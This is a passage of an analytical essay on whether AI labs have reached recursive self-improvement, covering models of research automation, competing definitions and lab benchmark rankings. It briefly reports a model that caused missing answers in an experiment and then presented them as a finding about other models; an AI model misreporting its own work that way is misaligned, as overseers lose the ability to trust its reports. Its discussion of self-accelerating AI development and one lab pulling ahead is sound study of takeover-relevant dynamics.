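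Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, models this partial automation. AI can improve by learning to do a larger share of research tasks, which he calls capability, or by doing its existing tasks with less compute, which he calls efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough, and each has its own version of *r* that must exceed 1.

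The estimate is 1.07 for efficiency, as shown in the table, and 3.45 for capability. Tadepalli derives the capability estimate from the growth of METR's time horizon and the task lengths in METR's test. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. When he varied all the inputs within their uncertainty, the loop sustained itself in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was weaker than capability in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

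In this model people always do some of the work, so a self-sustaining loop requires automation to keep advancing quickly, but not to become complete. But the capability estimate assumes that AI can do any task up to a certain length, measured in human working time. Yet some of the decisions that people still make, such as which project to abandon, may take only minutes. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so the dispute about chips is another reason to doubt it.

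Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough measurement of the current loop. They assume that software efficiency and research input have each tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

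To estimate the actual gain, they take the fourfold increase in output that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% a point. In the simple model, *r* × *f* would be about 0.6, as in the case above where AI partly replaces human work.

Their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining is plausible, but the margin is less certain than it looks. The staff poll was about a different model, Mythos Preview, and probably overstated the gain. Correcting for that would lower the 9%. But the 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list another estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%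 if research input were still tripling. Research input may have grown faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of research compute going to its internal coding agents rose a hundredfold over six months.

METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, but this does not settle the matter because the company's staff and chips also changed over the same period.

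### Four pictures of automation

Participants at the CSET workshop often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four of these pictures, which differ in what happens to *r* and *f*.

In the **explosion**, AI takes over a growing fraction of research. It raises productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then multiplies it by 10, 100 and 1,000. Tasks that are hard to automate do not hold research back for long, because faster progress soon overcomes them. Both *r* and *f* are high enough to keep their product above 1.

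The **fizzle** can look the same for a while. AI automates more and more of the research, so *f* rises, but *r* is too low for each round of improvement to drive the next, and capabilities level off fairly early.

In the **Amdahl** picture, AI writes the code and runs the experiments but cannot invent a new research programme or operate a data centre. As AI speeds up its share of the work, *f* falls towards zero. People remain closely involved, and progress stays manageable.

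In the **expanding pie** scenario, people also remain central, but progress may be very rapid. Whenever AI masters one set of tasks, researchers find that further progress requires a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

Today's evidence fits all four. Claude's 80% share of merged code could be an early stage of an explosion or of a fizzle. It is also what the Amdahl picture predicts, since code is easy to specify and test. Choosing among the many projects that Anthropic's staff now propose could be a new kind of work for people or the next task for AI to learn.

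This is why both camps at the workshop could explain away evidence against their views. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automated more research tasks, people who expected a plateau could answer that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. We can infer little about *r* from the share of tasks that AI performs, and *f* may not stay high even if it is high today.

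Evidence about the mechanism would be harder to explain away. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Toner and colleagues would track whether people keep taking on new kinds of work, and how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then proposing them, then setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for proposing experiments or setting strategy, though TasteVal has since begun to measure how well AI proposes experiments. They also caution that there may be little data on the highest-level tasks until shortly before full automation.

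## Arguments that the trigger is partly met, and that it is not

OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in current AI systems and explains the term as AI development "itself accelerated by AI". It also asks the American government to measure "progress toward RSI", which suggests that RSI has not yet been reached. In September, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to "full RSI". OpenAI thus used the term both for something it already does and for something it may reach later.

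Other companies also differ on what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others count only AI that improves models fully autonomously. The disagreement is mostly about how to define the trigger, since hardly anyone disputes that agents write most of the code or that people choose the research goals.

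### The argument from help

The case for saying that the trigger is partly met runs as follows:

1. Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, from AI that contributes materially to better AI up to AI that does all the work.
2. AI now contributes materially, while people still do part of the work.
3. The trigger is therefore partly met.

Whether the trigger counts as partly met depends on the scale in step 1. Someone who treats any material help as the trigger should conclude that it is fully met.

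The best-known phrase for this argument comes from *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the use of AI to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He acknowledged that this was not the same as an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code". There was little evidence for the argument at the time. Altman cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive, but METR's first trial, which ended the month the essay was published, found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI while believing they worked faster.

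More evidence came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and described it as its first model "instrumental in creating itself". Futurism's *Creation Myth* answered "Not quite", because early versions of the model had helped with jobs such as debugging its training. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), by the policy writer Dean Ball, quotes OpenAI's fuller list. The research team also used Codex to track patterns during training, propose fixes, and build applications that showed how the model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. An engineer who did all this would have contributed to the model without creating it, so the list supports step 2 but not OpenAI's description.

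Ball had set out the reasoning a week earlier in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He does not expect a single recognisable event, and thinks the automation of AI research is "in some important sense" already happening. He argues that AI research is largely a laborious search for small efficiency gains, and that much of this work is software engineering, which models do well. Models often fail to come up with interesting hypotheses, but a brilliant researcher with many automated juniors could test ideas that would otherwise go untested.

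Ball is much less sure how large the effect will be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated one company's yearly efficiency gain at about 400% with people doing the research. Ten times as many researchers might raise this to 4,000% if easy gains are plentiful, though Ball thinks that unlikely. Automation might instead raise it to 800% or 480%. Any of these increases would count as material help.

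Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, dates the beginning of recursive improvement earlier. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* starts with the formulas that tell a training program how to adjust a network's weights. Researchers once derived them by hand for each new family of models, until software such as Theano automated the job and opened deep learning to many more people. Drexler argues that thousands of tools now remove similar obstacles, that many of them are AI systems improved by the same research, and that people connect them into larger workflows. On this view, AI "already does" recursively improve, though no single AI is rewriting itself.

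Critics can object that the forecasters made no predictions about AI that only helps human researchers, so such help does not partly test their forecasts. Good set aside the period of partnership between people and machines, and Yudkowsky excluded Engelbart's tools. Drexler's version also faces the problem that if the improvement comes from thousands of tools shared by many organisations, no project owns the loop, and there is no reason to expect any one project to pull ahead.

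A defender of the view that the trigger is partly met can reply that Yudkowsky himself described a person who reinvests 0.1% of all earnings as having a real, though extremely weak, feedback loop. If recursion has degrees, it makes sense to say that a company has some of it. That much is right, but a cause can come in degrees even when its effect does not, so a small amount of recursion may produce none of the effect expected from the trigger.

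### The argument from autonomy

Those who say that the trigger has not occurred start from a stricter description of it:

1. The trigger is AI doing most of the work of improving AI, without people directing it.
2. People still choose the problems, judge the results and decide which ideas go into the next model.
3. The trigger is therefore not met.

On this basis, Anthropic says, "We are not there yet." Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote that report, described a milestone that is easier to check in the May newsletter *Import AI 455*, namely a model that trains its successor from end to end (Clark 2026). He did not expect to see this in 2026 but thought an example possible within a year or two. He was more confident about small models, because frontier models cost far more and rely on many people working extremely hard. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute,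 a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that autonomous recursive self-improvement means AI designing the next version of itself, then the next, and so on.

Many sceptics accept the same description but doubt that AI will meet it soon. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the prospect "distant". Engineers organise, direct and evaluate the work of today's coding agents, whereas self-improving agents would have to manage all of it themselves. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts the concept itself and asks what the "self" is supposed to be. The question is reasonable, because a model that writes training code is a different set of weights from the model the code produces. But it is a weaker objection to the forecasts, since Yudkowsky's 2013 paper allowed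 for an AI that builds a better successor and never edits itself.

The evidence for step 2 is good, though it is changing quickly. In February 2026, Claude led none of Anthropic's research and development, where leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% by August. By then, Claude was at least handling large chunks under close direction in about 90% of the work. Someone who counts everything Claude helps with could say that AI already takes part in most of the work, but taking part in a task falls far short of doing it without direction.

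Anthropic itself objects that directing the work may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. Between them, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Anthropic cites Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI is automating the perspiration. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, people could concentrate on setting directions, which is a few per cent of the work. Each person would steer far more research than before, and the acceleration would still compound. Anthropic says it has not reached recursive self-improvement, but it expects to get much of the effect without it.

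Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, disputes this in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He argues that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents at once, but fewer people can keep 30 or 40 busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He adds that agents are better at raising one score than at balancing many, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Managers also argue over which projects get the chips, and Lambert expects those disputes to continue however good the models become.

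Amdahl's law supports part of each side's argument. If setting research directions takes 5% of the work and that part never shrinks, research can become at most 20 times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Automating everything else therefore can't keep progress compounding by itself, as Anthropic suggests. But a factor of 20 is far above any measured speed-up, and the pace could rise for a long time before the work left to people stopped it from rising further.

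Neither side defines "without people" carefully enough. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects that current progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's stated aims also include "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". If having people involved were enough to prevent the trigger, OpenAI could prevent it forever by having someone sign off on each training run, without slowing anything down. Autonomy should therefore mean that progress would continue about as well without people's decisions, even if people still take part.

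### The argument from precedent

The third argument is aimed at people who count assistance:

1. If help from AI counts as recursive self-improvement, so does any software that helps to build its own successors, because a coding agent and a compiler both save engineers work.
2. Compilers and chip-design software have helped to build their successors for decades.
3. So either the trigger was met decades ago or assistance is not the trigger. In neither case does the label identify anything new about the present.

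Engineers routinely use one version of a compiler, the program that translates code people write into instructions a chip can run, to build the next. Chip designers use computers to lay out and check the circuits of faster computers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this kind of progress as recursive self-improvement in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "We've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time." He counted Google Search, code editors, autocomplete and Claude Code as parts of the same smooth speed-up. He said he had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in economic growth figures and could not find it, and he expected AI to blend into the same curve.

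John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, cites a narrower precedent, saying that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. His argument avoids comparison with compilers, but its precedent does not go back as far.

Patel objected that an AI able to replace a person would be "labor itself". A compiler makes engineers more productive, but a company that wants another engineer still has to find one, and Patel thinks talented people are what most companies lack. He also pointed out that growth has not always been smooth, since it rose from about 0.02% a year ten thousand years ago to about 2% now. Karpathy maintained that the recent pattern would hold, although he also expected the curve to become extremely steep. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, called the view "weird", and the two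 expectations do seem hard to reconcile.

However, Patel was explicitly talking about true human-level AI and excluded today's coding agents. The objection shows that a real trigger may still come, but not that present automation differs from a compiler. One way to test for a difference is to suppose that researchers had to use an older version of each tool. An AI company would probably lose little by using a two-year-old compiler that supported the same chips, but with two-year-old coding models it would lose nearly everything that its agents now do, because Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code then. Taking compilers away would halt the company, but that shows how much it depends on compilers, not how much improving them speeds up further improvement.

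The argument from precedent therefore rules out a definition under which any assistance counts, but not one that measures how much recent improvements speed up the next ones. Even if the label is meaningless, something new may be happening. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would be noteworthy regardless of what the cause is called.

### The graded and threshold readings

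Even when it is settled how far the trigger is met, a forecast's predictions depend on whether the trigger is read as graded or as a threshold. One project's advantage should already be growing a little if the trigger is graded, whereas nothing unusual should happen until automation passes some level if it is a threshold.

Altman's essay describes a singularity that happens "bit by bit", which fits the graded reading better. The larva metaphor points the other way, because a caterpillar can't fly at all until it becomes an adult. In June, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor at the Wharton business school, made a clearly graded prediction that companies should release models and products more often if even very limited self-improvement is possible. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not elsewhere. The prediction is easy to check, but a company can also release more often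 by making each release smaller. Drexler's view is closer to a threshold, since he describes incremental change from relieving a single bottleneck and a revolution if all of them were broken.

The simple model of software progress shows how both readings can be right about different effects. In that model, *r* measures how much research improves software and *f* measures how much better software adds to research effort. Suppose a company's staff and chips grow at a steady rate *g*. In the long run, research input grows at *g* plus *f* times the growth of software, and software grows at *r* times the growth of research input. Putting the two together gives

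growth of software = *r* × *g* / (1 − *r* × *f*)

If better software added nothing to research, *f* would be 0 and software would grow at *r* × *g*. The feedback multiplies this pace by 1 / (1 − *r* × *f*).

| *r* × *f* | Long-run pace of software progress, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No steady pace, because progress keeps accelerating |

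The pace rises with every increase in automation, as the graded reading requires, but acceleration becomes self-sustaining only at a threshold of 1. A project's advantage over its rivals also grows gradually, but very unevenly. If two projects have automation levels of 0.5 and 0.4 and copy nothing from each other, they progress at 2 and about 1.7 times the pace without feedback. At 0.95 and 0.85, they progress at 20 and about 6.7 times that pace. The same difference in automation makes the leader about 1.2 times as fast as its rival in the first case and about 3 times as fast in the second. So even on the graded reading, partial automation should produce a lead that is easy to miss.

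The argument from help affects the forecasts only on the graded reading, because on the threshold reading a partly met trigger counts as unmet.

The argument from autonomy depends on the threshold reading to show that the forecasts remain untested. Without that reading, heavy automation short of full autonomy should already have had some effect, and forecasters would have to say how much. Anthropic can't cite its "not there yet" to postpone every test, because it also expects large effects from automation that people still direct.

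Karpathy's claim about precedent is about a label, so it doesn't depend on either reading. A critic who used it as evidence against the forecasts would need the graded reading. Software has helped people build better software for decades without any project gaining a decisive lead, but this counts against the forecasts only if weak feedback loops should produce small leads.

### Hard cases

Invented or unusual cases show what each definition picks out. The cases below separate properties that usually go together.

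| Case | Does AI help materially? | Does AI do most of the work without people? | Does each improvement help to find the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated architecture search | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Models that grade training data | Yes | No | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| AI does 99% of the work, but people pick the experiments | Yes | It does most of the work, but under direction | Probably, up to a limit |
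| A fully automated lab that is no faster than a human one | It replaces people but does not speed up progress | Yes | Not so far |

In **automated architecture search**, a program proposes designs for a neural network, trains and scores each one, and uses the scores to choose new designs. It belongs to AutoML, a set of methods for automating the choices that go into building a model. Drexler notes that cleverer ways of choosing a model's settings often need a tenth of the computation of trying every combination. The program needs no human help within its task, so a definition based only on autonomy within a task would count it. But the networks it finds usually do nothing to improve the program, so the self-improvement loop does not close. Similarly, an AI that writes a chess program is no better at thinking afterwards. Lambert recalls immense excitement about AutoML during his doctorate,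 from 2017 to 2022, and says that it never changed his job.

**Models that grade training data.** This is closer to real recursion. A model in training produces an answer or carries out a task, another model compares the result with a written set of rules, and the training process rewards the behaviour that fits. A better model can grade better, which helps to produce a better model still. Pachocki says that AI usually does this evaluation in one of the two main methods of training models to behave well. *Supervising AIs improving AIs*, a research agenda on AI safety, distinguishes improvement through training algorithms from improvement through training data, and holds that current models owe most of their behaviour to the data. If so, a grader acts on the part of training that most shapes how a model behaves.

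This loop closes without any AI doing research in the usual sense, so a count of automated research tasks could miss it. People still write the rules, and if a grader approves a bad kind of answer, its successor may learn to give that kind of answer. Pachocki calls the method effective on average but sometimes brittle, because it relies on the situations covered in training. Nobody has published how much a given improvement in the grader improves the next model, so the case shows recursion, but its strength is unknown.

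**AI does 99% of the work, but people pick the experiments.** Suppose one round of research used to take 100 hours, including one hour for people to pick the experiment. If AI now does the rest instantly, and chips are plentiful, a round takes only the hour people spend choosing, and research runs 100 times as fast. Patel similarly argues that when AI does 99% of any job, the last 1% becomes extremely valuable because it is the bottleneck for everything else.

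Letting the AI choose the next research steps would be a better test than counting the hours people work, which cannot settle this case. If the AI's choices were half as good as people's but took a second, the lab would progress much faster without its people. Keeping them would then be a policy choice, perhaps a wise one, and the trigger would be met in substance. If the AI's choices produced no progress, people would still be necessary, however few minutes they spent. Present models appear to be between these extremes. In Anthropic's test of next steps in research, a judge preferred the models' suggestions to most of the researchers' weak decisions but to only about a fifth of their strong ones.

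A lab could replace its whole staff with AI and still progress at the old pace, perhaps because the supply of chips had always limited its experiments. It would fully satisfy the strict definition based on autonomy, but we would have no reason to expect it to pull ahead of rivals that employ people. If it didn't pull ahead, that would refute only predictions that autonomy alone would produce a lead. Yudkowsky's forecast would remain untested, because in 2013 he made self-sustaining returns part of the condition.

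This case shows that the forecast depends on the return on each improvement, not on autonomy itself. Autonomy matters because people eventually become the slowest part of the loop. The definition can include returns without becoming circular, provided an assessor measures the lab's own pace and ignores its rank. The assessor would also have to watch several rounds of improvement, since a lab that begins at human speed could accelerate once its researchers start to improve.

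### Checking the forecasters' conditions

The early forecasts required different combinations of ability, autonomy, share of the work, returns and, in some versions, confinement to one project. Current automation does better on some of these criteria than on others.

| Condition | Version | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Good: far beyond any person at every intellectual activity | Unmet |
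| Ability | Yudkowsky in 2013: between an improved compiler and a fast von Neumann | Possibly met |
| Autonomy | Good: machines design all later machines | Unmet |
| Autonomy | Yudkowsky in 2008: the AI rewrites its own thinking procedures | Partly met |
| Share of improvement | Bostrom: more than half comes from the system's own work | Partly met, perhaps close |
| Returns | Yudkowsky: each round makes a sufficiently large next round possible | Not shown, and probably unmet |
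| Confinement | Yudkowsky's local version: a project keeps its improvements to itself | Partly met |

Good's ability condition is the easiest to judge. It is not met, because choosing research goals is an intellectual activity and Claude still trails skilled people at it. Yudkowsky's range is wide, and today's models very probably fall within it because they do far more than an improved compiler. An explosion becomes possible at some unknown point in that range, and whether the models have reached it depends on returns.

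Models help debug their own training and rewrite training code, which gives the 2008 version some support on autonomy. But people still decide what to rewrite and whether to use the result, and most of the changes are to the systems around a model. It is debatable how many of them affect the way the next model thinks.

Bostrom's crossover is the condition on which honest assessors could most easily disagree. Judging it requires a way of dividing credit between people and AI. One method is to estimate the share of current progress that would disappear without AI. At a progress multiplier of 1.7, the estimate from Lifland and colleagues, that share is about 41%; at a multiplier of 2 it would be half. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true share could be above or below half. The calculation also covers a whole company and its models, whereas Bostrom wrote about a single system.

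The evidence on returns is weaker than on any other condition. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate *r* × *f* at about 0.6, below the threshold of 1 but with a wide margin of error. Lambert sets a higher standard for recursive self-improvement, requiring a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. The first two requirements match Yudkowsky's. The third is too strict, because a loop can lose a good deal to friction and still accelerate as long as *r* × *f* stays above 1. Lambert may well be right that friction will keep *r* × *f* below 1, but that depends on how large the losses are.

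Confinement is about whether improvements leave a company, regardless of how the company ranks. Anthropic withheld the most informative evidence in METR's assessment because it might speed up other developers, so some improvements stay inside the company. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents to outside customers, as Yudkowsky thought Engelbart might as well have done with his tools. Researchers everywhere also share the kind of software that Drexler describes. Someone who treats confinement as part of the prediction should leave this row out of the assessment.

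Together, the rows support the argument from autonomy over the argument from help, but only on the question of what the forecasters said. None of their versions of the trigger is clearly met in full. This judgement could quickly become out of date, because several ingredients are partly present and Claude led none of Anthropic's research as recently as February.

### Classifying after seeing the result

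With so many definitions, people can easily choose one after they know how the companies rank. Both critics and defenders of the forecasts can do this without being dishonest, because every definition has respectable supporters and knowing the result makes one of them seem natural.

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" is already changing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) files posts under "recursive-self-improvement" and explains the term as AI systems helping to train their successors. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has existed for years, and a forecast written with Good's machine in mind would have failed long ago. If readers apply this broad meaning to older predictions, those predictions will appear to be about events the forecasters never mentioned.

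Financial incentives can push in the same direction. Salvaggio notes that METR's report on acceleration at Anthropic, which Anthropic commissioned, appeared shortly before the company's stock market debut, for which it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may pay more for a company if they think recursive self-improvement is already under way. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Mollick as seeing "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June report. A company that feared regulation would have the opposite incentive, to insist that recursive self-improvement was still far off. These motives are a reason not to let companies decide when the trigger has occurred, though they don't make any particular statement false.

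Ball describes a subtler version of the mistake. Ball expects that if automation greatly speeds up AI progress, many people will fail to notice, just as someone standing by the road would see little difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300. Ball also expects pundits to conclude, because they saw no speedup, that the promised automation never amounted to anything.

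One protection would be to have assessors classify the work without knowing how the company compares with its rivals. They could receive records of who did which work in a lab, how often people changed the outcome and how the pace responded to better models, with the company's name and benchmark rankings removed. They would record a verdict on each condition before anyone compared the verdicts with the gap between rivals. OpenAI's policy paper proposes part of what this would require. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop common indicators of progress towards recursive self-improvement and to have qualified outsiders check the companies' figures.

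The other protection is to fix the definition early, including how it treats borderline cases. Clark's milestone is unusually well suited to this because it describes an event and gives a rough date. But he expects small models to train their successors before frontier models do, so anyone who adopts his definition should say now whether a small model would count. By the time one succeeds, they will also know whether any company has gained a lead, and that could bias their answer.

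## How close the leading labs are

The companies' ranking is easier to observe than the trigger, because anyone can test a public model. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress. Anthropic's lead lasted about eight days, because by November 17 Epoch AI had tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that it roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

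### How the index works

No single benchmark can track the companies for long. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. The index therefore draws on more than 50 benchmarks. It gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and each model a capability *C*, and assumes that

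expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Fitting the capability and difficulty values to all the known scores at once makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If one model took only an old test and another took only a new one, a third model that took both connects them. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes the index's scale.

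Epoch AI estimates the margin of error by repeating the calculation on 500 resampled versions of the data. In its September data, the 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Both intervals extend about three points either way, which equals about two and a half months of progress.

Existing scores also change when Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data from around June, GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7, although neither model had changed. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Lee compared it with Fable 5.1, but 169 in November. A difference of a point or two therefore can't establish which company is ahead.

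### Who has led, and by how much

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 more leaders through June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, so some leads ended on differences well within the margin of error.

The companies were less evenly matched than this turnover suggests. In the September data, first place passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. But OpenAI held it for 596 of the 635 days between the release of o1-mini in September 2024 and that of Fable 5 in June 2026. Google held it for the other 39, in two spells. OpenAI therefore led for most of the period in which coding agents took over writing code, but rarely by much.

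The same data can show whether the gap grew. The table shows the daily distance between the leader and the best public model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged over each period. The last column gives the same average for the best Chinese model.

| Period | Leader to second of the three | Leader to third of the three | Leader to best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6 points | 6.2 points | 7.4 points |
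| 2025 | 3.1 points | 5.4 points | 5.5 points |
| January to August 2026 | 2.4 points | 5.7 points | 8.2 points |

The gap in points between the first two companies barely changed while Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few per cent to more than 80%, but the gap in time shrank. Before the first reasoning models, the frontier advanced by about 6 points a year, so a gap of 2.5 points equalled five months of progress. The frontier now advances by 14 points a year, so the same gap equals about two months.

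The lead varied widely around these averages. OpenAI ended 2024 with a lead of 7.5 points because o1 used a new way of training models to reason, which its rivals soon adopted. OpenAI also led by 5.8 points for five weeks from April 23, 2026, when it released GPT-5.5 Pro. About half of that lead came from the extra computation that "Pro" models use on each question. The standard GPT-5.5 was only 2.7 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model.

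A rival took 126 days to pass the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, then 112 days for GPT-5.3 Codex, 96 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 47 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Much of this apparent speedup comes from one very good model, Fable 5, which passed both GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day.

The companies are also close on other tests, though in a different order. In September, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra on its top two indices, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, while Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra higher. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second. The same model came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields that include chip design, cybersecurity and recursive self-improvement. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it "bad at software engineering" in *Evaluating Recent Model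 Releases on GDPx*, and Fable 5.1 had also beaten the first GPT-6 Astra in that area. Since much of AI research is software engineering, Anthropic may have a larger advantage in automating its research than the overall scores suggest.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees. This is some evidence that the tie is not just a product of exam-style benchmarks.

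It is weaker evidence that the two are equally useful for research, because both may have passed the easy items and failed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. If a company's next model stopped making such mistakes, it could be much more useful for research even if its score rose only slightly. When Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard for an employee.

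### Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese companies have stayed further behind, and their distance from the leader has varied more. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7, a level OpenAI's o1 had passed five weeks earlier. By December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind the first model to pass its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reduced the lag to just over four months and the score gap to about five points.

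The best Chinese model does not always have downloadable weights. In May 2026 it was Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba offered only through its own servers. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 2.5 points lower. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which scored 152.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score seven months earlier.

Tests of a narrower skill give similar figures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's newsletter estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of that range.

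These lags and the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things. Those two companies work on their next models at the same time, and either may finish first by a few days. A company several months behind can read what the leaders have published, test their public models and train its own on the answers. Its lag therefore depends partly on when the leaders release their models and how much they reveal, as well as on how many chips it has. Whether a lead is decisive depends mostly on how far behind the nearest rival is, but open-weight models could stay six months behind whether the top two companies were tied or five months apart.

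In mid-August, the best public models from three American companies (Google, xAI and Meta) and three Chinese ones (Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek) all scored between 155 and 157.4, five to seven points below Fable 5. Nationality alone therefore does not explain which labs are behind. Google's score came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its smaller, cheaper models. Google had not released a new "Pro" model since February, which may explain some of its distance from the leaders.

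### Models in use before release

These scores cover only public models. The gap between two companies' internal models is the public gap, plus whatever the leader has gained since its last release, minus whatever the follower has gained since its own. Suppose two companies' public models tie, but one company's internal model is seven points better than its public one and the other's is three points better. The first company is four points ahead. If both had gained seven points, the public scores would still give the right gap, though each would be seven points too low.

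Public scores can be misleading, as they were in spring 2026. Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March, when the company polled them about their output. Epoch AI's June data include an early version of that model and Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, but no score for either. When OpenAI appeared to lead by 5.8 points in late April and May, the index was therefore comparing its newest model with one that Anthropic had already surpassed internally. OpenAI's real lead was probably smaller, and might not have existed, unless OpenAI also had a much better unreleased model.

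By November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored about seven points above Fable 5.2 on the company's own version of the index. If a point means about the same on both scales, the gap is roughly half a year of progress at the public trend. There is no comparable score for OpenAI's internal models, so this doesn't establish that Anthropic was ahead.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders see what a model can do before releasing it. A research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day, as Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*. OpenAI spent weeks previewing GPT-6 Astra's mathematical results while explaining that the model's cyber abilities needed stronger safeguards, according to *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*. The public scores understated OpenAI's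 position during those weeks.

A lab can also release only a restricted version of a model. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) notes that Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale but kept Mythos, a version without the same safeguards, for vetted groups. If the safeguards make Fable refuse some benchmark tasks or do worse on them, its score understates the capability available to Anthropic's own researchers.

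### Pauses and delays

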